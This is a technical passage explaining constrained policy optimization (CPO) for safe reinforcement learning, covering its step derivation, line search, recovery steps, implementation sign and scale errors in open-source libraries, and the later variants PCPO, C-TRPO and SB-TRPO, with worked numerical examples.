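For reward, Achiam and colleagues used $\kappa=0.95$, which with $\gamma=0.995$ spreads the weight over about 18 timesteps. For cost, the ant and humanoid robots needed a value below 1. At $\kappa=1$ the estimated effect of the parameters on cost was much too large, and the algorithm made unsafe updates. The researchers tried three values and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. At 0.5 the weight covers only about two timesteps, so a danger twenty timesteps ahead affects the estimate only if the critic already predicts it.

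### Four quantities from the batch

Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters, $\theta_k$ their current values and $x=\theta-\theta_k$ the step. The algorithm needs four quantities:

- $g$, the gradient of the surrogate reward, which lists how fast the reward rises with each parameter;
- $b$, the gradient of the surrogate cost return;
- $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence;
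- $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, the excess of the current cost return over the limit, which is negative when the policy is feasible.

The predicted changes in reward and cost are then $g^Tx$ and $b^Tx$, and the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12x^THx$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero at the current policy, so its gradient there is zero and the approximation has no linear term.

The matrix $H$ has a name, the Fisher information matrix, and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives the connection in a few lines. The divergence from the old policy to the new one is the average of $\ln\pi_k(a|s)-\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)$ over the old policy's actions. Only the second term depends on $\theta$, so $H$ is the average of $-\nabla^2\ln\pi_\theta$. At $\theta=\theta_k$ this equals

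$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)^T\right]$$

TRPO and CPO put the two policies in opposite orders in the KL divergence, but both use the same $H$, because differentiating the reversed divergence twice also gives $\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta\nabla\pi_\theta^T/\pi_\theta$ at the current parameters. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes KL divergence as locally symmetric for this reason. The two orders and the quadratic formula agree closely only for small steps. If the warehouse robot lowers its probability of cutting through the forbidden zone from 0.2 to 0.19, the two orders give 0.000321 and 0.000317, and the formula gives 0.000313. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the two orders give 0.044 and 0.037, and the formula gives 0.031.

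### Solving for the step

The simplified problem is

$$\max_x\ g^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^Tx\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^THx\le\delta$$

The cost limit is a flat plane, with safe steps on one side of it, and the trust region is an ellipsoid centred on the current policy. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\nu$ to the cost limit and another, $\lambda$, to the KL limit. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

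$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

The multiplier $\nu$ does the job of a penalty weight, since the step improves reward minus $\nu$ times cost, and $\lambda$ sets the length. The rest of the solution depends on only three numbers besides $c$ and $\delta$:

$$q=g^TH^{-1}g,\qquad r=g^TH^{-1}b,\qquad s=b^TH^{-1}b$$

Suppose first that the cost limit does not matter. Then $\nu=0$, $\lambda=\sqrt{q/2\delta}$, and the result is TRPO's step, $\sqrt{2\delta/q}\,H^{-1}g$. If that step satisfies $c+b^Tx\le0$, it is the answer. Otherwise the best step lies where the plane meets the surface of the ellipsoid, and substituting $x$ into the two limits gives

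$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{\lambda c+r}{s}$$

This works only if the plane reaches the trust region. Of all the points on the plane, the nearest to the current policy is $x=-cH^{-1}b/s$, where $x^THx=c^2/s$. The test is therefore a comparison of $c^2/s$ with $2\delta$:

- If $c^2/s\le2\delta$, the plane cuts or touches the trust region.
- If $c^2/s>2\delta$ and $c<0$, every step in the trust region is safe, and CPO takes TRPO's step.
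- If $c^2/s>2\delta$ and $c>0$, no step in the trust region is safe, and CPO needs a recovery step.

The original paper's formulas have $\delta$ where the formulas here have $2\delta$. The paper's main text limits $\tfrac12x^THx$, but its appendix drops the $\tfrac12$. Copying the appendix formulas without doubling $\delta$ makes steps too short by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and sends some policies into recovery unnecessarily. The appendix also minimises $g^Tx$ instead of maximising it, which reverses the sign of $r$.

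With several costs, there is no such short formula, so the algorithm has to search numerically for $\lambda$ and one multiplier per cost. This is still far easier than searching over thousands of parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.02$. The trust region is then a circle of radius $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. Let $g=(3,4)$ and $b=(2,0)$, so increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. This gives $q=25$, $r=6$ and $s=4$.

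Suppose the current policy is slightly under its limit, with $c=-0.1$. TRPO moves along $g$ to $(0.12,0.16)$. The predicted cost rises by $2\times0.12=0.24$, which puts it 0.14 over the limit. For CPO, $c^2/s=0.0025$ is less than $0.04$, so the plane cuts the circle. The formulas give $\lambda\approx20.66$ and $\nu\approx0.98$, and the step is about $(0.05,0.194)$. The first parameter moves only as far as the limit allows, and the rest of the movement goes into the second. The predicted gain in reward is 0.92, which is 8% less than TRPO's 1.00.

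The same $g$ and $b$ produce quite different steps at other values of $c$:

| Excess $c$ | Step | $\nu$ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | +1.00 | −0.26 |
| −0.3 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | +1.00 | −0.06 |
| −0.1 | (0.05, 0.194) | 0.98 | +0.92 | 0 |
| +0.2 | (−0.10, 0.173) | 2.65 | +0.39 | 0 |
| +0.5 | (−0.20, 0) | recovery | −0.60 | +0.10 |

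At $c=+0.2$ the policy is over its limit, but a single step can bring it back within the limit and still increase reward. At $c=+0.5$ no step within the trust region can reach the constraint plane, because $c^2/s=0.0625$ is larger than the trust region allows.

### Avoiding the matrix inverse

Every formula above contains $H^{-1}$. The humanoid policy in the CPO experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so its $H$ has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take a great deal of computation. The algorithm needs only the vectors $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, so it uses the conjugate gradient method to solve $Hx=g$ and $Hx=b$ without forming $H$.

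The method needs only the product of $H$ with a given vector $v$. Neural network software can compute this by taking the gradient of the KL divergence, taking the dot product of that gradient with $v$, and differentiating the result. The method starts from $x=0$ and moves along $g$ by the best distance for that direction. It then computes the remainder, $g-Hx$, and combines it with the previous direction to get a new one, chosen so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress.

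For example, let $H$ have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $g=(1,1)$. The first move reaches $(0.667,0.667)$ and leaves a residual of $(-0.333,0.333)$. The second direction is $(-0.222,0.444)$, and moving 0.75 of the way along it reaches the exact answer, $(0.5,1)$. With $n$ parameters, the method needs at most $n$ moves in exact arithmetic. In practice it stops much sooner. FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses ten moves by default.

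Stopping early leaves an error, and so does a poorly estimated $H$. A batch may contain almost no information about some combinations of parameters, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ then produces very large steps along them. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. FSRL adds 0.1, so a direction in which $H$ has a value of 0.001 is treated as 0.101, and its component of $H^{-1}g$ shrinks about a hundredfold. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) explains that the calculation can become unstable without damping, but that too much damping makes the step follow the ordinary gradient and lose the benefit of $H$.

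Accounts differ on how much computation the update takes. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO's whole update takes only slightly more than computing the gradient, partly because they computed the products with $H$ on a tenth of the data. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) argues instead that conjugate gradients "do not make TRPO cheap", because every iteration needs another product and the computation grows with the network and the batch. CPO runs conjugate gradients twice per update, once for reward and once for cost.

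### Checking the step

The solution is exact for the simplified problem, but the real surrogates are curved and the KL divergence is not quite quadratic. Suppose the robot only ever faced the corner, and its policy had a single parameter, the log-odds of cutting through. If the probability of cutting through is 0.2 and $\delta=0.02$, the quadratic formula allows the log-odds to rise by 0.5. This raises the probability to 0.29 and gives a true KL divergence of 0.024, which is over the limit.

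A backtracking line search catches this kind of error. It tries the full step, then 0.8 of it, then 0.64, and so on, recomputing the surrogates and the KL divergence without the approximations each time. In the corner example, 0.8 of the step gives a divergence of 0.015, which passes. OpenAI's *Spinning Up* tutorial reports that for TRPO the full step usually passes, and that one reduction is usually enough when it does not.

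The code of OmniSafe (2023), another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows what a typical CPO line search checks. The average KL divergence must not exceed $\delta$, though an older description in OmniSafe's documentation allows $1.5\delta$. If the policy was under its cost limit, the surrogate cost must stay under that limit and the surrogate reward must not fall. If it was over the limit, the surrogate reward may fall, but the surrogate cost must not rise. After twenty failed attempts, the code keeps the old policy.

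The cost check is weaker for policies over the limit because a shortened step corrects only part of the violation. Shortening a step brings the new policy closer to the old one, which helps when the old one is safe but not when it is over the limit. In the worked example with $c=+0.2$, the full step returns the policy exactly to the limit, but half the step leaves an excess of 0.1. A line search that required full compliance would reject every shortened step and leave the unsafe policy in place.

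All these checks use the batch that produced the step. They catch errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but they cannot detect an unrepresentative batch, an inaccurate critic or a shift in the states the robot visits. Of these three sources of error, the theorem bounds only the shift in states.

### Recovery steps

When no step in the trust region appears safe, CPO ignores reward and goes in the direction that lowers the cost fastest for a given KL divergence:

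$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\,H^{-1}b$$

In the example with $c=+0.5$, this step is $(-0.2,0)$, which lowers the predicted cost by 0.4 and leaves an excess of 0.1. If the predictions are right, the next update can remove that excess with an ordinary step. The step changes continuously between the two formulas. As $c$ rises towards 0.4, the safe part of the circle shrinks to the single point $(-0.2,0)$, and the ordinary step approaches that point.

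Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that recovery can trap a policy at a low reward when the cost limit is zero. Their example resembles the two-step room problem, with entry probability $p$ and costly-action probability $q$, except that avoiding the costly action inside the room earns a reward of 1. The best safe policy always enters and never takes the costly action. But recovery optimises only cost, and entering the room more often never lowers it. The update reduces $p$ and $q$ together, and recovery never ends because the cost approaches zero without reaching it. If $p$ starts at 0.3, the agent will never enter more than 30% of the time.

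The trap depends on the limit being zero. With a positive limit, recovery stops once the cost is low enough, and ordinary steps can raise $p$ again. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient in a simulated driving task with a limit of zero. The angles were mostly around or above 90°, and they infer that CPO spent much of its time in recovery. That is plausible, but the angle alone is not enough to show it, because ordinary steps can also exceed 90°. In the worked example with $c=+0.35$, an ordinary step is at 98° to $g$.

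Their own method avoids both a separate recovery phase and the closed-form solution, which they call "numerically fragile" when $H$ is large or nearly singular. The formulas subtract numbers of similar size, such as $q$ and $r^2/s$, so small errors in $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ can change $\lambda$ a lot.

### A margin from cost shaping

Because so many approximations separate the theorem from the algorithm, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. They replace the cost $C$ with a larger one,

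$$C^+=C+\Delta,\qquad\Delta\ge0$$

and require the return of $C^+$ to stay under the limit. The true cost return is never higher, so a policy that just meets the tightened limit has some room to spare.

In most of the paper's experiments, $\Delta$ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, predicted by a small network trained alongside the policy. The horizon is 5 steps for the simplest robot and 20 for the ant and humanoid. Suppose the warehouse robot spends 5% of its steps in the forbidden zone and another 10% in places where the network predicts a 30% chance of entering it soon. With $\gamma=0.99$, its true cost return is 5, which is at the limit, but its shaped cost return is $5+3=8$. The robot has to drive more carefully until its shaped cost return falls to 5.

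Shaping also spreads a rare cost over the steps that lead up to it. The algorithm can then learn from steps where the robot comes close to the zone without entering it, for which the original cost would be zero. This could help offset the short memory of the cost advantage at $\kappa=0.5$. Achiam and colleagues found that shaping generally improved compliance with the true limit.

However, the designer cannot directly control the size of the margin, which depends on how often the robot comes near danger and how well the network predicts it. In a part of the warehouse the robot has never seen, the network may predict no danger, and the margin then disappears where it would be most useful. A designer who wants a fixed margin can lower $d$, though that gives no advance warning of danger.

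### Fresh and carried multipliers

A Lagrangian method also steps along $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, if it uses the same kind of trust region. In fact, with $\nu=0.98$ and the same radius, it takes exactly CPO's step in the worked example. What differs is where $\nu$ comes from. CPO solves for it from scratch at each update. A Lagrangian method carries it over and adjusts it according to the latest cost:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \nu_k+\alpha\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\right)$$

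Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate that the designer must choose. Achiam and colleagues used 0.01 for their comparison. At that rate, with a steady excess of 0.5, the multiplier rises from $\nu=0$ by 0.005 per update and takes about 200 updates to reach 0.98. Until then the updates put too little weight on cost. A larger excess makes the multiplier rise faster, but it still lags because it starts to rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

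The multiplier can also be too large. If it has climbed to 5 during a period of violations, the step at $c=-0.1$ becomes $(-0.174,0.099)$, which lowers the reward although the policy is already safe. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. Wagner and colleagues point out that with a cost limit of zero the multiplier can never fall, because the cost return cannot go below the limit.

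CPO needs no learning rate for $\nu$ and adjusts it without lag, but relies heavily on a single batch. If the true excess is $-0.1$ and a noisy batch gives an estimate of $+0.2$, CPO's multiplier jumps from 0.98 to 2.65. The same error would move the Lagrangian multiplier by only 0.003. The Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over between updates, which averages out noise across many batches but slows its response to real changes.

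### Units and signs in published code

CPO's step $x$ doesn't depend on the scale of $g$, since doubling every reward just doubles $\lambda$ and $\nu$. It does depend heavily on the scale of $b$ relative to $c$. If the algorithm overestimates $b$ by a factor of two at $c=+0.2$, it moves the first parameter by $-0.05$ instead of $-0.10$ and removes only half the excess. This may be how the inflated cost gradients at $\kappa=1$ led to unsafe steps.

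Published implementations do not always keep $b$ and $c$ on the same scale. OmniSafe takes $c$ from the total, undiscounted cost of an episode, but computes $b$ from the average cost advantage per step. $b$ would have to be multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ to match a discounted cost return, or by roughly the number of steps in the episode to match an episode total. OmniSafe's update function does neither. Unless the advantages are rescaled before they reach it, the computed distance to the plane is much too large. In the worked example with $c=-0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the code would compute $b=(0.02,0)$ and $c^2/s=25$, treat the entire trust region as safe, and take TRPO's step. The line search would not catch the error, because it would measure a cost increase of 0.0024 instead of 0.24. Such an implementation mostly alternates between TRPO steps below the limit and recovery steps above it. FSRL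 has a related problem, because by default it divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation but leaves $c$ in its original units.

OmniSafe's formula for $\nu$ also contains $\lambda c-r$, as in the original appendix, but its $g$ points towards higher reward, so the derivation requires $\lambda c+r$. Even with matching units, the code would therefore set $\nu=0$ at $c=-0.1$, which gives TRPO's step. The line search would shrink that step four times, to about $(0.049,0.066)$, where the predicted gain in reward is less than half of CPO's. FSRL has the correct sign, but it rescales every proposed step to length 1 before the line search, and if all ten attempts fail, it leaves the policy at the last rejected one. An experiment with "CPO" may therefore test a noticeably different algorithm from the paper's.

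### Gaps and safeguards

OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, a guide to a competing algorithm, attributes CPO's errors to sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inverse of $H$. Errors also come from the critic and from starting with a policy that already exceeds the cost limit.

| Gap between theorem and code | Safeguard | What remains exposed |
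|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise in $c$, $g$ and $b$ | Large batches, a new cost measurement at every update, and the margin from cost shaping | The line search reuses the same batch, so it cannot detect an unlucky one |
| Critic error | Generalised advantage estimation, which mixes in observed costs | At $\kappa=0.5$ the cost gradient still depends mostly on the critic |
| Linearisation of reward and cost, and the quadratic KL formula | Line search on the actual surrogates and KL divergence | The surrogates still assume the old policy's states |
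| Approximate $H^{-1}$ | Damping, then the line search | The line search can shorten a badly aimed step but cannot turn it |
| Infeasible starts | An ordinary step back to the limit if one exists, otherwise a recovery step | The return can take many updates, and recovery ignores reward |

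## Guarantees for modified updates

CPO lets cost rise to the limit as soon as doing so improves reward, ignores reward when cost is too far above the limit, and needs products with the matrix $H$ in both cases. Five later methods each change at least one of these features and have their own theorems. Most of these theorems describe an idealised update rather than the one the code performs.

As before, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the excess over the limit, $q=g^TH^{-1}g$, $r=g^TH^{-1}b$ and $s=b^TH^{-1}b$. The worked example again uses $H=I$, $\delta=0.02$, $g=(3,4)$ and $b=(2,0)$.

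### PCPO: a reward step, then a projection

To avoid CPO's recovery steps, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes TRPO's step as if there were no cost limit. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If KL divergence measures "nearest", the simplified problem has the solution

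$$x=\eta H^{-1}g-\max\left(0,\frac{\eta r+c}{s}\right)H^{-1}b,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}$$

The first term is TRPO's step. The second term removes exactly the predicted excess cost, so the update has a solution whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. With several costs, PCPO projects onto each limit in turn.

In the worked example with $c=-0.1$, TRPO's step is $(0.12,0.16)$, and PCPO's projection moves it to $(0.05,0.16)$. The predicted gain in reward is 0.79 for PCPO and 0.92 for CPO. PCPO gains less because the projection shortens the step and PCPO does not use the room this leaves in the trust region. The KL divergence is 0.014, below the limit of 0.02.

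When the policy is far over the limit, PCPO looks much better than CPO, partly because its step leaves the trust region. At $c=+0.5$, CPO's recovery step lowers reward by 0.60 and still leaves an excess of 0.10. PCPO goes to $(-0.25,0.16)$, which lowers reward by 0.11 and leaves no excess, but the KL divergence of that step is 0.044, more than twice the radius.

PCPO's theorem for a feasible start relies on the fact that projecting a point onto a convex set never takes it further from any member of that set. The old policy belongs to the set onto which PCPO projects, so the new policy is no further from the old one than the policy produced by TRPO's step. CPO's bound therefore applies unchanged, and the cost return can exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. The reward return can fall by at most the same expression with the reward version of $\epsilon_C$.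 The proof requires the constraint set to be convex. It is convex in the action probabilities, because the predicted cost is linear in them, but generally not in the parameters of a neural network. The proof also swaps the order of the policies in the KL divergence, which is harmless only for small steps.

From an infeasible start, the old policy lies outside the set, and the projection can add to the distance. In the simplified problem the addition follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Getting from an excess of $c$ down to the limit takes a divergence of $c^2/2s$, and the rest of the step is at right angles to that and has a divergence of at most $\delta$. The bound becomes

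$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta+c^2/s}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the infeasible case, PCPO bounds the cost relative to the limit itself. This is more than CPO's theory offers, which guarantees only that a recovery step can't raise the cost by more than a certain amount. The infeasible case is the one that matters in two of the six tasks that Yang and colleagues tried, because they set the limit to zero in those two.

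The projection can go far outside the trust region when $s$ is small. If the cost gradient in the example were $(0.2,0)$ instead of $(2,0)$, the projection at $c=+0.5$ would have to move the first parameter by $-2.5$, and the KL divergence would be about 3.1, more than 150 times the radius. A batch with few costly steps could easily produce a gradient that small by chance. PCPO has no line search to catch this, which Yang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. They used a very small radius of $10^{-4}$.

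The reward bound in PCPO's theorem for infeasible starting policies is wrong as stated. Suppose a one-step problem ($\gamma=0$) has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other with no reward or cost. The current policy takes the costly action half the time, and the cost limit is 0.3. PCPO has to cut that probability to 0.3, which lowers the reward by 0.2, but the theorem implies that reward can't fall when $\gamma=0$. The proof reuses the argument from the feasible case, which drops the surrogate's predicted change in reward because it is never negative there. From an infeasible start it can be negative, as it was at $c=+0.5$.

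Yang and colleagues also give a version that measures "nearest" by Euclidean distance between parameters, which replaces $H^{-1}b$ in the projection by $b$. The KL version can stop at the limit only where $g$ and $b$ are parallel, which is the right condition for a constrained optimum, whereas the Euclidean version stops where $H^{-1}g$ and $b$ are parallel, which is generally a different point. They state a theorem that the Euclidean version still improves reward for small enough steps if no singular value of $H$ is above 1, but there are counterexamples. Let $H$ have 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, with $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,2)$ and $c=0$. The reward step points along $(1,10)$, and the Euclidean projection turns it into a multiple of $(-3.2,1.6)$, which lowers reward. The KL projection gives a multiple of $(0.49,-0.24)$, which raises it.

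### C-TRPO: a barrier in the trust region

CPO's ordinary step ignores the cost limit until a single step could reach it, and then often lands exactly on it. If the cost estimate from the batch is even slightly too low, the next policy exceeds the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proposed C-TRPO, which changes the distance measure so that moving towards the limit uses up the trust region faster the closer the policy already is.

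They multiply all returns by $1-\gamma$, which turns a discounted total into an average per step. A limit of 5 at $\gamma=0.99$ becomes 0.05. On this scale, let $m$ be the margin between the current cost and the limit, and $a$ the predicted change in cost. C-TRPO takes a convex function $\phi$ of the margin whose slope becomes infinitely steep at zero, such as $-\ln x$ or $x\ln x$, and measures how far it rises above its tangent line:

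$$\Psi(a)=\phi(m-a)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)\,a$$

This barrier term is zero when the predicted cost doesn't change, and C-TRPO sets it to infinity when the predicted cost is over the limit. The update maximises the surrogate reward subject to

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\beta\,\Psi(a)\le\delta$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. There is no separate cost constraint.

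The exact version of the method uses the new policy's true cost return instead of the predicted one, and puts the old policy first in the divergence. That divergence grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost limit. If the current policy is safe, the exact trust region therefore contains only safe policies, whatever its radius. No algorithm can use this region directly, because it would need to know each candidate policy's cost return in advance.

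The practical version departs from this in several ways, and the order of the policies matters. The experiments use $\phi(x)=x\ln x$ with $\beta=1$. With the new policy first, this barrier stays finite at the limit, where it equals the margin $m$. If $m=0.005$ and $\delta=0.01$, a policy predicted to land exactly on the limit uses only half the trust region. With $-\ln x$, the barrier would be infinite there in either order.

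To compute the step, C-TRPO approximates the whole left-hand side by a quadratic, which amounts to replacing $H$ with

$$H+\beta\,\phi''(m)\,bb^T$$

and then taking TRPO's step. Suppose first that the numbers in the worked example are already per-step averages. At $c=-0.1$ the margin is 0.1, $\phi''(m)=1/m=10$, and the new matrix has 41 and 1 on its diagonal. The step is $(0.004,0.199)$, with a predicted gain of 0.81. That is 13% less than CPO's gain, but C-TRPO has used only 7% of the margin, and CPO has used all of it.

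The result is quite different if the same numbers are discounted totals at $\gamma=0.99$. Dividing by 100 gives $m=0.001$ and $b=(0.02,0)$, so the matrix has 1.4 and 1 on its diagonal. The step becomes $(0.091,0.169)$, which is predicted to exceed the limit by 0.08 on the original scale. C-TRPO's line search checks the full barrier and rejects this step. If each attempt is 0.8 times the last, the search accepts $(0.046,0.086)$, with a gain of 0.48, about half of CPO's.

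The logarithmic barrier doesn't have this problem, because $\phi''(m)=1/m^2$ and the factors of $1-\gamma$ cancel. Maximising $b^Tx$ over the new ellipsoid shows that the predicted cost rises by at most $m\sqrt{2\delta/\beta}$, so every step in the quadratic trust region is predicted to be safe if $\beta\ge2\delta$. For $x\ln x$ the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{2\delta m/\beta}$, which can be larger than the margin when $m<2\delta/\beta$.

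C-TRPO's barrier is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, so C-TRPO falls back on the same recovery step as CPO, and does so more often. At $c=+0.2$, CPO can still take an ordinary step that removes the excess and raises reward by 0.39, whereas C-TRPO's recovery step lowers reward by 0.60. C-TRPO also continues recovery until the cost is some way below the limit (80% of the limit in the experiments), because policies that started unsafe could otherwise get stuck at the boundary.

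The bound on one update is

$$V_C(\pi_{k+1})\le V_C(\pi_k)+a+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta(\beta)}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma},\qquad \delta(\beta)=\delta-\beta\,\Psi(a)$$

where $V_C=(1-\gamma)J_C$. The reasoning is that whatever part of $\delta$ the barrier uses is no longer available for KL divergence. This bound has one factor of $1-\gamma$ in the denominator where CPO's has two, but that isn't an improvement. Multiplying CPO's bound by $1-\gamma$ to get per-step averages cancels one factor as well. The two match only if $\epsilon_C$ comes from unscaled advantages, although the paper's definitions scale advantages along with returns. Read consistently, the theorem is CPO's with $\delta(\beta)$ in place of $\delta$.

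The reduction in $\delta$ is usually tiny. In the first version of the example, $\delta(\beta)$ is 0.0197 instead of 0.02, which tightens the error term by 0.7%. If C-TRPO is safer than CPO, it is because C-TRPO leaves some margin unused, which can absorb errors before they violate the constraint.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that the update approaches CPO's as $\beta$ goes to zero. This holds for the full barrier, which becomes a hard constraint at the cost limit. The quadratic version approaches TRPO's step instead, because the extra term in the matrix vanishes and only the line search is left to enforce the cost limit.

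The strongest theorems for C-TRPO apply in continuous time, where the parameters flow along the update direction instead of moving in discrete steps. The first is that a flow that starts safe stays safe. The second is that the reward return converges to that of the best safe policy. If several safe policies tie for best, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy, as measured by C-TRPO's divergence.

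The worked example shows why the flow can't cross the limit. The first parameter moves at a speed of $3/(1+4/m)$, so the margin changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\frac{6m}{m+4}$$

which is about $-1.5m$ near the limit. The margin shrinks exponentially and never gets to zero. This also explains how the flow can reach an optimum that lies on the limit. A fixed barrier penalty added to the reward would change which policy is best and stop short, but here the barrier only affects the route.

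Both theorems assume a finite problem, exact gradients and a parametrisation rich enough to represent every policy, such as a table of action probabilities. They also assume that every policy visits every state. Global convergence relies on a change of variables to the share of discounted time spent on each state and action, which makes both reward and cost linear. A neural network trained in discrete steps has none of these properties, and the paper has no theorem on how small the steps would have to be.

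### SB-TRPO: only part of the possible cost reduction

C-TRPO keeps CPO's recovery step, and with a cost limit of zero it would almost always be in recovery, because the margin can never be positive. Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for this case. They start from the version of the room problem in which recovery traps the policy. If the policy enters the room with probability $p$ and takes the costly action there with probability $q$, the cost return is $\gamma pq$ and the reward return is $\gamma p(1-q)$, so the best safe policy has $p=1$ and $q=0$.

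The proof that recovery never reaches it compares two updates. If a recovery step raised $p$, another step with the same new $q$ but the old $p$ would have a smaller KL divergence and, as long as $q$ is above zero, a lower cost. The first step therefore can't be the one that lowers cost most. So $p$ never rises, and the reward return never exceeds $\gamma$ times the starting value of $p$.

It can end up well below that. With very small steps and $\gamma$ close to 1, the recovery direction leaves the product

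$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-q)$$

unchanged. A policy that starts at $p=0.3$ and $q=0.5$ is therefore heading for $q=0$ and $p\approx0.18$, with less than a fifth of the available reward.

The argument holds only if $q$ stays above zero, which depends on the order of the policies in the KL divergence. Wagner and colleagues put the old policy first, which makes the divergence infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. CPO as originally written puts the new policy first. Setting $q$ to zero then gives a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ inside the room, but the room accounts for only 0.3% of discounted time at $\gamma=0.99$, so the average is 0.002. This is below the limit if $\delta=0.01$, so an exact CPO update could remove the costly action at once and raise $p$ afterwards. The trap is still a concern for neural networks, because the usual ones never give an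 action a probability of exactly zero, so the cost never reaches zero either.

SB-TRPO's remedy is to ask for less. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost return of any policy in the trust region. The update maximises reward subject to the KL limit and

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\left(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated to C-TRPO's barrier strength. At $\beta=1$ the update has to make the largest possible cost reduction, which is what CPO does when the limit is zero. At $\beta=0.75$ it makes three quarters of that reduction and can use the rest of the trust region to improve reward. In the room, it can lower $q$ without having to lower $p$. The constraint always has a solution, so there is no recovery phase.

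For finite problems and any starting policy, the cost return of the exact update converges to the lowest achievable value. If $\beta$ is below 1, the reward return also converges to the highest value any lowest-cost policy can achieve.

The proof mixes policies so that their returns mix in the same proportions. If the costs levelled off above the minimum, mixing a little of a lower-cost policy into the current one would give a policy inside the trust region with a lower cost. Each update must achieve a required fraction of the possible reduction, so the cost would eventually fall below the level where it supposedly settled. For reward, suppose the policies approached one that has the lowest cost but not the best reward. Near it lies a policy $\pi'$ with the same cost and more reward. A mixture with a share $\beta$ of $\pi'$ and $1-\beta$ of the current policy meets the cost requirement and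 eventually fits in the trust region, so the update would have to earn at least as much reward as the mixture, which contradicts the assumption. The proof keeps $\beta$ below 1 because $\pi'$ alone might give zero probability to actions the current policy still takes, which would make the divergence infinite.

Under the exact update, the cost return never rises from one policy to the next. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the total cost during training could be large. Wagner and colleagues say they are concerned with the final policy and assume that training takes place where violations do no harm. SB-TRPO also has no direct way to use a positive cost limit, so it would keep reducing cost after the policy was safe enough, even though this lowers reward.

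The implementation simplifies the problem further. It computes TRPO's step $\Delta_r$ and the recovery step $\Delta_c$ and takes a weighted average of them,

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\Delta_r+\mu\Delta_c$$

with the smallest $\mu$ that gives the required cost reduction. In the worked example these steps are $(0.12,0.16)$ and $(-0.2,0)$, with predicted cost changes of $+0.24$ and $-0.4$. At $\beta=0.75$ the required reduction is 0.3, which gives $\mu\approx0.84$ and a step of $(-0.15,0.025)$. Reward falls by 0.35.

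The exact solution of the same simplified problem is $(-0.15,0.132)$, which reduces the cost just as much and *raises* reward by 0.08. The average lies on a straight line between two points on the circle, so it falls inside the circle and uses only 58% of the permitted divergence. Wagner and colleagues use the average to avoid the exact formula.

The theorem for this version covers only short steps with exact gradients. Some sufficiently short step along $\Delta$ lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. A short enough step also doesn't lower reward if $\beta<1$ and the angle between the recovery step and the reward gradient is at most 90°. In the example the angle is 127°, so the reward guarantee doesn't apply.

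The table compares the methods on the worked example. Each cell gives the step, the predicted change in reward and the predicted excess afterwards. C-TRPO's row treats the numbers as per-step averages.

| Method | $c=-0.1$ | $c=+0.2$ | $c=+0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (0.05, 0.194); +0.92; 0 | (−0.10, 0.173); +0.39; 0 | (−0.20, 0); −0.60; +0.10 |
| PCPO | (0.05, 0.16); +0.79; 0 | (−0.10, 0.16); +0.34; 0 | (−0.25, 0.16); −0.11; 0 |
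| C-TRPO | (0.004, 0.199); +0.81; −0.09 | (−0.20, 0); −0.60; −0.20 | (−0.20, 0); −0.60; +0.10 |
| SB-TRPO, $\beta=0.75$ | needs a limit of zero | (−0.15, 0.025); −0.35; −0.10 | (−0.15, 0.025); −0.35; +0.20 |

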